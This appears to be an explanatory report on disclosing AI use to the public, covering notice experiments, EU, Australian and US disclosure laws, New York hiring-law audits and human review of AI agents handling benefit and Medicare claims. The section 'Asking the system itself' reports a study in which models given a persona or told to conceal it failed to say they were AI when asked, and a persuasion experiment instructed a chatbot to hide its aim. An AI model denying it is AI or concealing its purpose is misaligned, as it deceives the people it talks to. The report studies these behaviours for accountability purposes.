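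People lost even more trust when a third party exposed the AI use. An institution comparing disclosure with silence should therefore allow for the chance that someone will find out. Suppose disclosure reduces trust by 16% and exposure reduces it by 24% (the second figure is invented). Silence preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below two in three. A lawsuit or a journalist can expose a whole system at once, so an agency that handles thousands of claims shouldn't assume that the chance of exposure is low.

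Disclosure can also raise trust. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports a positive effect of disclosing ChatGPT's role, from a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that, in a study of research abstracts, readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text came from, while disclosure settled readers' suspicions and made the text more trustworthy. This suggests that a notice may lower trust less, or even raise it, where people already suspect AI. An agency could test this by asking a separate sample of claimants, before the trial, who they think decides claims.

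### Disclosing the person behind the chatbot

Some services instead conceal human involvement behind a chatbot, with staff reading the difficult messages and replying through the same window. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) studied such a service with 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company. The chatbot introduced itself to everyone as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". A random half of the customers also read at the start that a human colleague would read their message if Lisa didn't know the answer. Separately, half were assigned to see a message announcing the colleague whenever one stepped in, while the others read only that Lisa was looking for an answer.

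| Notice about human staff | Words per customer message | Staff replies per chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 0.74 |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 |
| When a person stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 |
| Both | 8.9 | 1.26 |

Customers who knew from the start that a person might read their messages wrote longer and more natural sentences. A follow-up experiment online suggested that they wanted to make a good impression. Lisa replied automatically only when the software's confidence in its interpretation of a message was above 95%, so longer messages went to staff more often. Either notice alone increased the number of staff replies by nearly 40%. But the notice shown when a person stepped in hardly changed average message length, so longer messages probably explain little of the extra work in that group.

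The experiment took place in February 2019 and used software that sorted messages into fixed categories. A current language model handles full sentences far better, so the extra work might largely disappear. The change in how people write could still matter to a benefits agency, because a claimant who knows that a caseworker will read the chat may describe his condition more fully, much as job applicants adapt their answers to the assessor they expect.

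About 38.5% of the customers assigned to the second notice never received it, because no employee had to step in. Gnewuch and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the effect on those who did receive it, using the same logic as the division by 0.25 above. Some of those customers may still not have read it. In a separate check, 120 people watched a video of such a chat and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed a person had been involved. The average was 1.5 with no notice, 3.8 with the notice at the start and 6.2 with the notice when a person stepped in. The first notice had the larger effect on how customers wrote, which is striking because it only raised the possibility that a person was involved.

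### Telling people what the AI is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested two kinds of notice in July 2026, in the week before the European Union's rule on telling people they are talking to AI took effect. They had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card labelled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

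Without a notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, it rose by 13.1 points, and an equivalence test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points. People in that group were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

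The AI label had no effect because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% in every group said so, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Inattention doesn't explain the result, since 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. A notice can therefore have no effect either because people miss it, as most of van der Goot's participants did, or because they already know the information in it. Researchers can detect the first problem by asking people whether they remember the notice, and the second by asking the group without a notice who they were dealing with.

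A refusal letter differs from a chat window because its reader can't tell from the text whether a person or software decided. A plain statement that software marked the claim for refusal could therefore be news to many claimants, and the null result for the AI label shouldn't be assumed to apply to them. The result for the instructions is more useful. When an agency's AI phones the warehouse worker to ask how far he can walk, he may realise that it is AI without knowing that it will compare his answer with a threshold. A notice that explains this gives him a reason to mention that he can walk that far only on good days.

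More explicit notices don't always change behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with AI that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A basic AI label again did not measurably change how people saw the system. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice. A trial that measured only trust would have overstated how well those warnings protected people.

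Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third notice disclosed the aim, the method and the order to conceal it all at once, so their experiment can't show which of these people reacted to. The order to conceal sounds sinister, and a benefits agency would have nothing similar to disclose. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas in real life some people would have read the notice and left.

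### Asking the system itself

A caller who misses the notice can still ask, "Am I talking to a person?" Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether AI systems answer truthfully in *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026). They asked six models 20 versions of the question in text, and asked two of those models in speech as well. They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before a conversation starts. Only a clear statement that the system was AI counted as disclosure, so an evasive answer such as "that's kinda deep for me" counted as a failure.

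Most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when they were prompted simply to be a helpful assistant. The rate fell below 50% for most of the text models when they were given a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, and below 1.5% for every text model when they were told not to say that they were AI. Under that last kind of prompt, the rate stayed below 25% even with an added instruction to always disclose when asked.

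The role-play result matters most for honest institutions. An agency that names its phone agent Sarah and describes her as a friendly claims adviser may unintentionally make the agent more likely to claim to be human. Gausen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 with single questions in English, so newer models may do better or worse, and a model might answer differently ten minutes into a call. An agency should test its own system with its own prompt, in every language it offers and at several points in the conversation. If the agent has no failures in 300 varied and independent trials, the agency can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

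Disclosure on request is a useful addition to a notice but a poor replacement for one, because it protects only people who ask. In most replies in the *RealityTest* study, people didn't ask directly.

### Choosing when and how to tell people

Companies have a commercial reason to disclose late. In Luo's experiment, later disclosure reduced the loss of sales, but a customer who learns about the AI after buying can't consider it when deciding whether to buy. Gnewuch and colleagues cite research in which customers felt fooled when they discovered that a helper they had thought was human was a chatbot. For a claim, the sensible times to disclose are before an AI interview begins, when the claimant can still ask for a person, and in the decision letter, when the claimant can still appeal.

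Choosing how much detail to put in a notice involves a trade-off. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice described AI's role, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the detailed notice lowered trust and willingness to subscribe. Both notices made readers more likely to check an article's source, and the detailed one had the larger effect. About two thirds of participants still preferred the detailed notice, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to open the details.

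The study had so few readers that it could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line notice. The researchers also told people to read the notice, so the results can't show which length people would read unprompted. An agency could reasonably put one plain sentence at the top of the letter and the details on the back, then test whether claimants find them.

Softening a notice's wording seems to make little difference. Schilke and Reimann's participants still lost trust when the notice stated that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. Gnewuch and colleagues replaced "If I don't know the answer" with "If the situation requires" in an online experiment with 410 people and found no difference in how customers wrote. However, van der Goot and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding selected information about a chatbot's expertise or weaknesses reduced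 the loss of trust. Grabe and Lübke's trial should show whether giving a reason for using AI helps on real calls.

A notice's prominence probably matters more than its phrasing. About a fifth of van der Goot's participants noticed a one-word disclosure in a greeting, while nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's noticed a disclosure shown on a card and a banner. The experiments differed in other ways, including how they asked about recall, but the gap is large enough to suggest that prominence matters.

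A notice should also tell people how to reach a person, and the evidence favours doing so early. Gnewuch and colleagues summarise an experiment with imagined service failures in which customers became more aggressive if they learned only after the chatbot failed that they could speak to an employee. In their own experiment, mentioning human staff at the start made customers more likely to ask for one. Even so, only 3.3% of all the chats contained such a request, so an agency needn't assume the offer will overwhelm its staff. Claimants may ask more often, however, because they have more at stake than someone dealing with a phone bill.

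For the warehouse worker, an honest notice might read: "Our software marked your claim for refusal, and a member of staff confirmed this without opening your medical file. To ask a caseworker to read the file, phone this number by 14 March." Few agencies would volunteer that the file was unopened, but it is the fact he most needs. If this notice increased appeals, the agency wouldn't know whether that fact or the phone number was responsible. It could find out by varying the two independently, so that a quarter of claimants get both, a quarter get only the fact, a quarter get only the phone number, and a quarter get neither. It could then use the whole sample to estimate the effect of each.

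### When lower trust is a good result

A fall in sales or trust hurts the institution, but it may mean that the notice is working. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) describes the aim as calibrated trust, or trust that matches what AI can reliably do. If an agency's model often misreads hospital forms, claimants who completely trust its refusals trust it too much. A notice that makes them check the letter against their records has helped them, even if they then rate the agency lower. Prajod's readers did something similar when they checked more sources.

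People can also be wrong to lose trust. Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to a prejudice against machines, because the same chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know what it was. But sales measure how persuasive a seller is, not whether customers needed what they bought. The company could test whether disclosure protected customers or put them off a good product by comparing how often buyers who were told about the chatbot and buyers who weren't later cancelled or complained. If those who weren't told cancelled far more often, the notice had probably prevented some bad purchases.

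A study should first check whether the notice made people's beliefs more accurate. In van der Goot's experiment, 26.6% of those who saw no notice thought Sara was human, compared with 14% of those who saw one. The researchers found no significant effect in a test that also covered "I do not know" answers. But the difference in "human" answers alone is 12.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 24, so the notice may well have informed some people.

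The agency can then check whether the notice helps claimants challenge wrong decisions rather than correct ones. In a made-up example, the agency refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and tests two notices.

| | No notice | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 200 wrong refusals | 20 | 36 | 36 |
| Appeals against the 800 correct refusals | 80 | 84 | 144 |
| All appeals | 100 | 120 | 180 |

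Both notices might lower trust equally and each lead to 16 more appeals against wrong refusals, but notice A might add only four appeals against correct refusals while notice B adds 64. Those appeals take claimants weeks of effort and leave reviewers less time for other appeals. Notice A might do better because it names the evidence the model used, so claimants can see whether a report is missing. To fill in such a table, the agency needs independent caseworkers to review a random sample of refusals in each group, including those nobody appealed.

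## Checking whether disclosure laws reach the people they protect

Trials of notices start with an institution that has agreed to send one. A disclosure law also has to reach institutions that would rather not send one, and it can fail before anyone drafts a notice. To help the warehouse worker, the law must cover the agency's software, and the agency must accept that the software is covered and send him a notice. He must then read the notice, understand it and act on it.

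### Measuring the six steps

| Step | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|
| The law covers the tool | Case logs, and the weight that staff give to the tool's output |
| The institution accepts this | Its legal assessments, public registers, answers to a regulator |
| It gives notice | Document checks and test applications |
| The person reads the notice | A survey of recipients and of similar people who got no notice |
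| The person understands it | Questions about who decided and what they can ask for, scored against the log |
| The person acts | Requests for review, appeals and complaints, counted per person affected |

If 80% of the cases reaching each step passed it, only 26% would pass all six, and a good result at one step does not rule out failure at another.

A document check means searching websites, job adverts and letters for the notice. It takes little work but misses notices emailed after someone applies. A test application catches those, because the researcher applies for a job under an invented name and keeps everything the employer sends. An invented benefit claim could be a crime, so a study of the agency would need real claimants to share their letters. For the survey, the researcher should sample from the institution's list of everyone whose case the tool handled, rather than from people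 who have complained, because they already know more than most.

Institutions usually supply the evidence on whether they accept that a law covers them. State auditors found that New York City relies on its agencies to self-report their AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson said this year's report documented a record number of algorithmic tools, but agencies may be using more tools or just reporting more of them.

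### A duty to say "you are talking to AI"

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Under its first paragraph, companies that provide chatbots, voice assistants or AI agents must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Because the duty falls on the system's provider, an agency that buys a phone agent depends on the seller to build in the notice.

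According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, this duty applies only when a system communicates directly with a person. The agency's phone agent therefore has to identify itself to the warehouse worker, but a model that reads his file and advises a caseworker does not.

Other parts of Article 50 cover deepfakes, systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data, and unreviewed AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. A refusal letter to one claimant doesn't inform the public, so the agency doesn't have to tell the claimant that AI wrote it. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, but the claimant can't see them.

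The worker could thus receive a perfectly lawful notice about the phone call and still believe that a person decided his claim.

### A duty to say "AI helped decide your case"

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people that they are doing so. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Article 86 adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

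The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duty to tell people, and most other rules for these high-risk uses, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It left Article 86 unchanged, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the classification rules too. A claimant who asked for an explanation today would probably be told that no system yet counts as high-risk.

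Tools already in use before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. An employer could therefore use an unchanged tool for years without the AI Act requiring it to tell applicants. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include the benefits agency's, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has covered some of these decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15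 require institutions to tell people that such decisions take place and to give meaningful information about the logic, both when they collect the data and when someone asks.

The word "solely" in Article 22 covers more than it seems to. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. European data protection regulators also don't accept token human involvement as a way around Article 22. If the caseworker confirmed the decision to refuse the worker without opening his file, the worker has a good argument that the GDPR protects him, but he needs the agency's log to make it.

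Australia's disclosure duty starts on 10 December 2026, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth lists three conditions: a computer program makes the decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it, the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and the program uses personal information about them. When all three are met, the organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of personal information used and the kinds of decisions involved. The policy must also separate decisions that programs make alone from those they contribute to, according to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*. But the policy describes only what the organisation generally does, so a rejected applicant who finds it still can't tell whether a program was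 involved in her case.

### American rules on hiring and insurance

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools and publish a summary. At least ten business days before using a tool, employers must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications it assesses. A notice on the jobs page of the employer's website is enough. Candidates can request another selection process, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes as a right to "opt out", but under the city's rule employers don't have to provide one.

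Illinois has required employers to notify employees about AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026. The statute leaves the timing and content of the notice to rules that the state has postponed, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's notice requirement starts on 1 October 2027. The notice must name the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. Legislators dropped earlier proposals to make employers explain the main reasons for a rejection and tell people about a right to opt out of data processing.

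State rules on health insurance claims mostly limit who may deny coverage. California requires licensed human review of denials and makes insurers describe their AI tools in their written policies. Texas bars automated systems from deciding, "wholly or partly", that care is medically unnecessary. These rules protect even patients who don't know about the AI. But patients can't check whether insurers comply, so regulators have to inspect the files. A study of these laws should therefore start with a random sample of denials rather than letters to patients.

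### One job application under six rules

Suppose the warehouse worker applies for an office job. An AI model scores his résumé 20 out of 100, a recruiter scores his interview 75, and he gets 70 on a typing test. His average is 55, and the employer rejects him because the pass mark is 60. If the model had given him 40, he would have averaged about 62 and passed. He was rejected because of the model's low score, but whether he has a right to know about it depends on where and when he applies.

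| Rule | Threshold | Does it cover him? | What he would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing | Probably not | Nothing about the score |
| New York City | The score is the only factor, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | No | Nothing |
| Illinois | AI used for a covered employment purpose | Unclear, since the duty refers to employees | Depends on the postponed rules |
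| Connecticut, from October 2027 | The output is a substantial factor | Probably | The tool's name, purpose and data |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk AI makes or helps make the decision | Yes, if the tool is new or significantly changed | That the employer used the system on him |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | The program does something substantially and directly related to the decision | Probably | A general description in a privacy policy |

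New York's law would apply if the employer gave the model's score a weight of 34% and the other two 33% each. That change would lower his total by less than half a point. Employers choose these weights themselves, so two companies can buy the same model and have different duties to their applicants, who can't see the weights.

A disclosure threshold can also be too broad. If every spelling checker triggered a notice, applicants would see the same notice everywhere and learn nothing from it. A legislator could test a threshold by applying it to a sample of logged decisions and counting those that would not require a notice even though a different AI output would have changed the result.

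### What checks in New York found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites for the bias audits and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires, about four months after enforcement began in July 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

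This does not mean that 96% of the employers with city jobs broke the law. An employer with no notice on its website may not use such a tool, or may use one that the law doesn't cover. It may also have emailed the notice to applicants, as the law allows, and the students wouldn't have seen it because they didn't apply. An employer breaches the duty to give notice only if it uses a covered tool and tells nobody, and the students couldn't identify those employers from their websites.

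Based on the count alone, the rate of compliance with the duty to give notice could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. It was 4% if all 267 employers used covered tools and the students missed nothing, and 100% if only the 12 employers that gave notice used them.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but companies with an easy answer are also more likely to reply. One employer said that, to comply, it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, so a missing notice can result from the law itself. Whether dropping the tools helps applicants depends on how well the recruiters who replaced them judge applicants.

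Employers have reasons not to admit that the law covers them. A published audit that shows lower selection rates for one group could help someone suing for discrimination, and the lawsuit may cost more than the city's fines. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer in the Cornell study posted its audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

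Even motivated searchers struggled to find and recognise the documents. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice. Only 31% of the records they thought might be bias audits were, and only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool used. The students had an hour of training, so ordinary applicants would probably do worse. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the results may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

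The numbers stayed low after the law's first months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found published audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though this figure also doesn't show how many of those companies the law covered.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports.

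The gap is strong evidence that the department's checks were poor, but weak evidence about how often employers break the law. All 32 companies had published bias audits, so the sample excluded companies that publish nothing. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 potential problems concerned the audits' quality, methods and posting, and the auditors' independence. The count therefore doesn't measure how many candidates missed a notice.

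The Comptroller's auditors also phoned 311, the city's hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. The hotline sent 75% of these test calls to the wrong place, and they never reached the department. One caller was told to take her complaint to the employer.

The department had received very few complaints and told the auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But complaints would likely be rare whether or not employers complied, because candidates who never receive a notice usually don't know there was a tool to complain about, and most people who phone to complain may not get through. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain, which would show whether complaints, its main source of evidence, are a reliable sign of non-compliance.

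### Finding the missing denominator

A regulator could settle the question the Cornell researchers couldn't. It would pick employers at random, including those that publish nothing, and ask each to demonstrate its hiring software and show how recruiters use the scores. Staff would decide which employers the law covers before checking websites and emails to applicants for notices, so that a missing notice can't influence the decision.

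Suppose the regulator inspects 200 employers and finds that the law covers 60, of which 24 gave notice. The compliance rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 52%. That interval is wide, but far narrower than a range from 4% to 100%. The regulator would also learn how many of the 60 had told it beforehand that the law didn't apply, which measures the second step in the chain.

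Researchers without legal powers can do part of this. Recruitment software companies sometimes name their customers, and former recruiters can describe how they used the scores. In Europe, applicants can request the personal data an employer holds on them, which may include a score. These methods over-represent well-known tools and willing informants, so they are better for finding breaches than for estimating how common they are.

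### Testing whether a law changed what people do

Neither the Cornell study nor the Comptroller's audit compared applicants before and after Local Law 144, or inside and outside the city, so they can't show whether the law changed who applied, who complained or who asked for another selection process.

Researchers could test this in Connecticut, because its disclosure duty starts on a known date and neighbouring states could serve as a comparison. They would recruit employers that hire in several states and record what rejected applicants do in the year before October 2027 and the year after. These figures for complaints and requests for a human assessment are invented.

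| Per 1,000 rejected applicants | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Neighbouring states | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 per 1,000

Subtracting the neighbours' change removes the effect of anything that affected all the states, such as growing public suspicion of AI. This comparison assumes Connecticut would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is easier to believe if the states had moved together for several years beforehand. To detect an effect of this size with 80% power, the study would need about 20,000 rejected applicants in each group in each year, even if their decisions were independent.

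They aren't fully independent, since only one state changes its law. A lawsuit that makes the news in Hartford could produce the same rise. The researchers should therefore repeat the calculation for each state that didn't change its law, as if it had passed one in October 2027. If several of them show "effects" of 3 per 1,000, Connecticut's figure is unremarkable.

Employers can also spoil the comparison by sending the Connecticut notice to applicants everywhere, which is simpler than keeping two versions. Applicants in neighbouring states would then receive it too, and the study would underestimate the law's effect. New York City's law presents the same problem on a smaller scale. It protects city residents, who could be compared with New Jersey applicants for the same jobs, but a notice on the employer's website reaches both groups.

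The EU's rules will start in every member state at the same time, so researchers can't compare member states that have the rules with ones that don't. They could instead compare people assessed by new tools with people assessed by older, exempt ones. But employers choose when to replace a tool and may do so because the old one worked badly, which could bias the comparison. In Australia, researchers could save a random sample of privacy policies before 10 December 2026 and again some months later. That would show whether organisations changed their policies, but not whether anyone read them.

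A study of appeals or complaints also has to account for what the law lets people do. Connecticut requires a notice but not an explanation of why an applicant was rejected. New York lets candidates ask for an alternative, but the employer can refuse. Applicants who read and understand a notice but do nothing may have correctly concluded that they had few options. The researcher can test this by asking a sample of them what they wanted to do and why they didn't do it.

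Measuring the earlier steps in the same study shows what to fix. If test applications show that 70% of covered employers now send the notice, but only 6% of applicants remember it, stricter enforcement would do little, though making the notice more prominent might help a lot. If most applicants remember the notice but think it means a person checked their application, the wording needs to change.

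## Designing and testing human review where AI agents handle cases

A notice may lead the warehouse worker to ask for a human review, but the review helps him only if the reviewer can find the agency's mistake. When an AI agent handles the whole case, the mistake may have happened days before the refusal, in a phone call or a request for records. The agency therefore has to decide at what point a person should check the AI agent's work, and then test whether that person catches errors.

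### Following one claim

On Monday the agent requests the worker's records from the local hospital, but it never contacts the private clinic where his surgeon works. On Wednesday it phones him, and he says he can walk 200 metres on a good day. It records only "200 metres". On Thursday it compares that figure with the agency's threshold, finds no surgeon's report, marks the claim for refusal and writes the letter.

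A caseworker listening to the call could have asked about the worker's bad days. One who checks the claim on Thursday could find the same mistake by playing the recording, but not by reading the agent's notes, which contain only the figure. She might well not notice that the surgeon's report is missing, because the file looks the same as it would if the worker had never had a surgeon. The worker would notice the missing report at once if someone showed him a list of the evidence.

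The total staff time needed for review varies widely depending on when in the process it happens. In this invented example, the agent refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and each proper review takes half an hour.

| Point of review | Cases a person handles | Staff time | Wrong refusals the reviewer sees | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the interview | 150 calls, 20 minutes each | 50 hours | Only those that begin in the interview | Minutes |
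| Before every refusal | 1,000 | 500 hours | 100 | Days, for everyone refused |
| After an appeal | 100 | 50 hours | 20 | Weeks without the benefit |
| Random sample of refusals | 50 | 25 hours | About 5 | None, but corrections come late |

Finding errors through appeals takes the fewest hours here, at 2.5 for each wrong refusal that reaches a reviewer, compared with 5 for review before refusal. But 80 of the 100 wrongly refused claimants never appeal, so nobody looks at their cases again.

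Human review can also come too late to help. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) describes a scenario in which a wheelchair user appeals an algorithm's denial of care and waits weeks for a person to see the case. By then her condition has worsened, and approving the care doesn't undo the harm.

Reviewing a random sample corrects few cases, but it is the only one of these review points that lets the agency estimate how often the agent is wrong without reading every file. Fifty files are too few for a precise estimate, because if five are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 21%. Narrowing it to 2 percentage points either side of 10% takes about 860 files. The agency should sample approvals as well, because people don't appeal against mistakes in their favour.

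*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining different kinds of oversight according to the stakes, with closer human involvement in cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. The benefits agency could reasonably let the agent approve clear claims, have a caseworker read the file before any refusal, and send appeals to someone else. If 500 hours of review is too much, the agency could start with the cases of people who would lose a benefit they already live on.

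### What makes a review accountable

A person can be present at one of these points without really reviewing the case. Six conditions make it possible to hold somebody responsible for a real review, and an auditor can check each condition in the agency's records.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| A named person is responsible | The log links the review to one member of staff, not a team account |
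| She has authority to reverse the decision | Her reversals take effect, and don't count against her targets |
| She has the original evidence as well as the agent's summary | The log lists the documents she opened and the recordings she played |
| She has enough time | Minutes spent, compared with the length of the file |
| She records her reasons | The reasons mention this claimant's evidence and aren't copied from the agent |
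| She did not make the first decision | A different person reviewed, with nothing to gain from upholding it |

Enough time for review is the easiest condition to check and probably the one agencies most often fail to meet. A caseworker who confirms sixty refusals in four hours has four minutes for each, which is not enough to read a forty-page medical file.

The original evidence matters because a summary leaves out anything the agent missed. A reviewer who reads only the summary will usually, and reasonably, agree with the agent. Having a second AI model check the first doesn't meet the last condition either if both work from the same incomplete file.

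*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. When Aadhaar led ration shops to deny people food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

### The clinicians in Medicare's programme

WISeR, the Medicare pilot that handled Keith Magnuson's requests, relies on human review before refusing a request. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, as stating that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine all recommendations for non-payment. In that statement, CMS does not say how long the clinicians spend on a case or how often they disagree with the AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has questioned whether they have enough time and authority to overrule the AI.

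Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit. The clinicians work for technology companies that earn money from requests they deny, except where the patient wins an appeal. CMS also scores the companies on quality, but a low score cuts their payments by only 5% to 10%.

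That penalty could be weak. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands. If appeals overturn roughly one denial in ten, as in Medicare Advantage, the company would earn an average of $90 per denial, or $81 after the largest cut for poor quality. A wrong denial would earn less on average if patients are more likely to win an appeal against it, but the company would still be paid in full whenever nobody appealed.

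Letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March suggest that some reviews were badly documented. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS wrote to Virtix Health, which handles requests in Magnuson's state, about "blank or incomplete decision letters" and questionable patterns of denials. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company there was supposed to decide within three days.

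Doctors' offices report signs that nobody read the evidence. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), an insurance supervisor at an Oklahoma radiology practice said reviewers overlooked information and asked for scans that were already in the file. A hurried clinician could make those mistakes as easily as software could.

None of this shows how many denials were wrong. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care, and the companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. One of them, Zyter, said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. EFF found that Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, but a high denial rate could mean careless reviews or many unjustified requests. CMS could check for careless reviews by giving the clinicians denials it already knows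 to be wrong and counting how many they reverse.

### Stepping in during the exchange

The best evidence on human intervention in an agent's work comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment covering 680,676 chats at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, in August 2024. Of 647 service workers, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise an AI agent that handled simple, standard problems, while they continued to answer other customers themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

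In the chats simple enough for the agent, average duration fell by 17% and customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within a week. Ratings rose slightly for the chats supervisors still handled, apparently because the supervisors could give those customers more attention.

Supervisors could take over at any time, and monitoring software also prompted them to step in when a chat was beyond the agent's ability or the customer was upset. The researchers compared 11,069 chats started by the agent with similar chats that workers handled alone.

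| Who stepped in, and why | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, after software flagged a technical problem | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| A worker, after software flagged an upset customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| A worker, on their own judgment | 12% | +10% | −3 points (not significant at the 5% level) | −0.52 |
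| Nobody | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could rescue a chat when the AI agent had met a problem it couldn't solve, although this took longer. They did badly once the customer was angry, replying more slowly, writing less and asking for less information than in other chats they took over. The researchers think the workers saw little chance of success and gave up. The software also flagged angry customers late in the chat, while workers who acted on their own judgment stepped in much earlier.

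Early intervention plausibly helps, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. Alibaba randomised workers but not when they intervened, so the customers who became angry may have had harder problems or shorter tempers than those in the matched chats, and they might have given low ratings to anyone. The bonus scheme may also have reduced effort, because workers earned a quality bonus on their ordinary chats but not on those eligible for the agent. That can't explain why they tried less with angry customers than with technical problems, since the pay was the same for both.

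A benefits agency could test when its AI agent should pass calls to a caseworker. It would randomly assign half of the calls to be passed on at the first sign of trouble, such as a claimant repeating an answer, and the other half at the usual point. The main outcome should be whether the file ends up complete and correct. Taobao's ratings and repeat contacts are poor substitutes, because a claimant can enjoy a call in which nobody asks for information the file needs, such as details about his surgeon.

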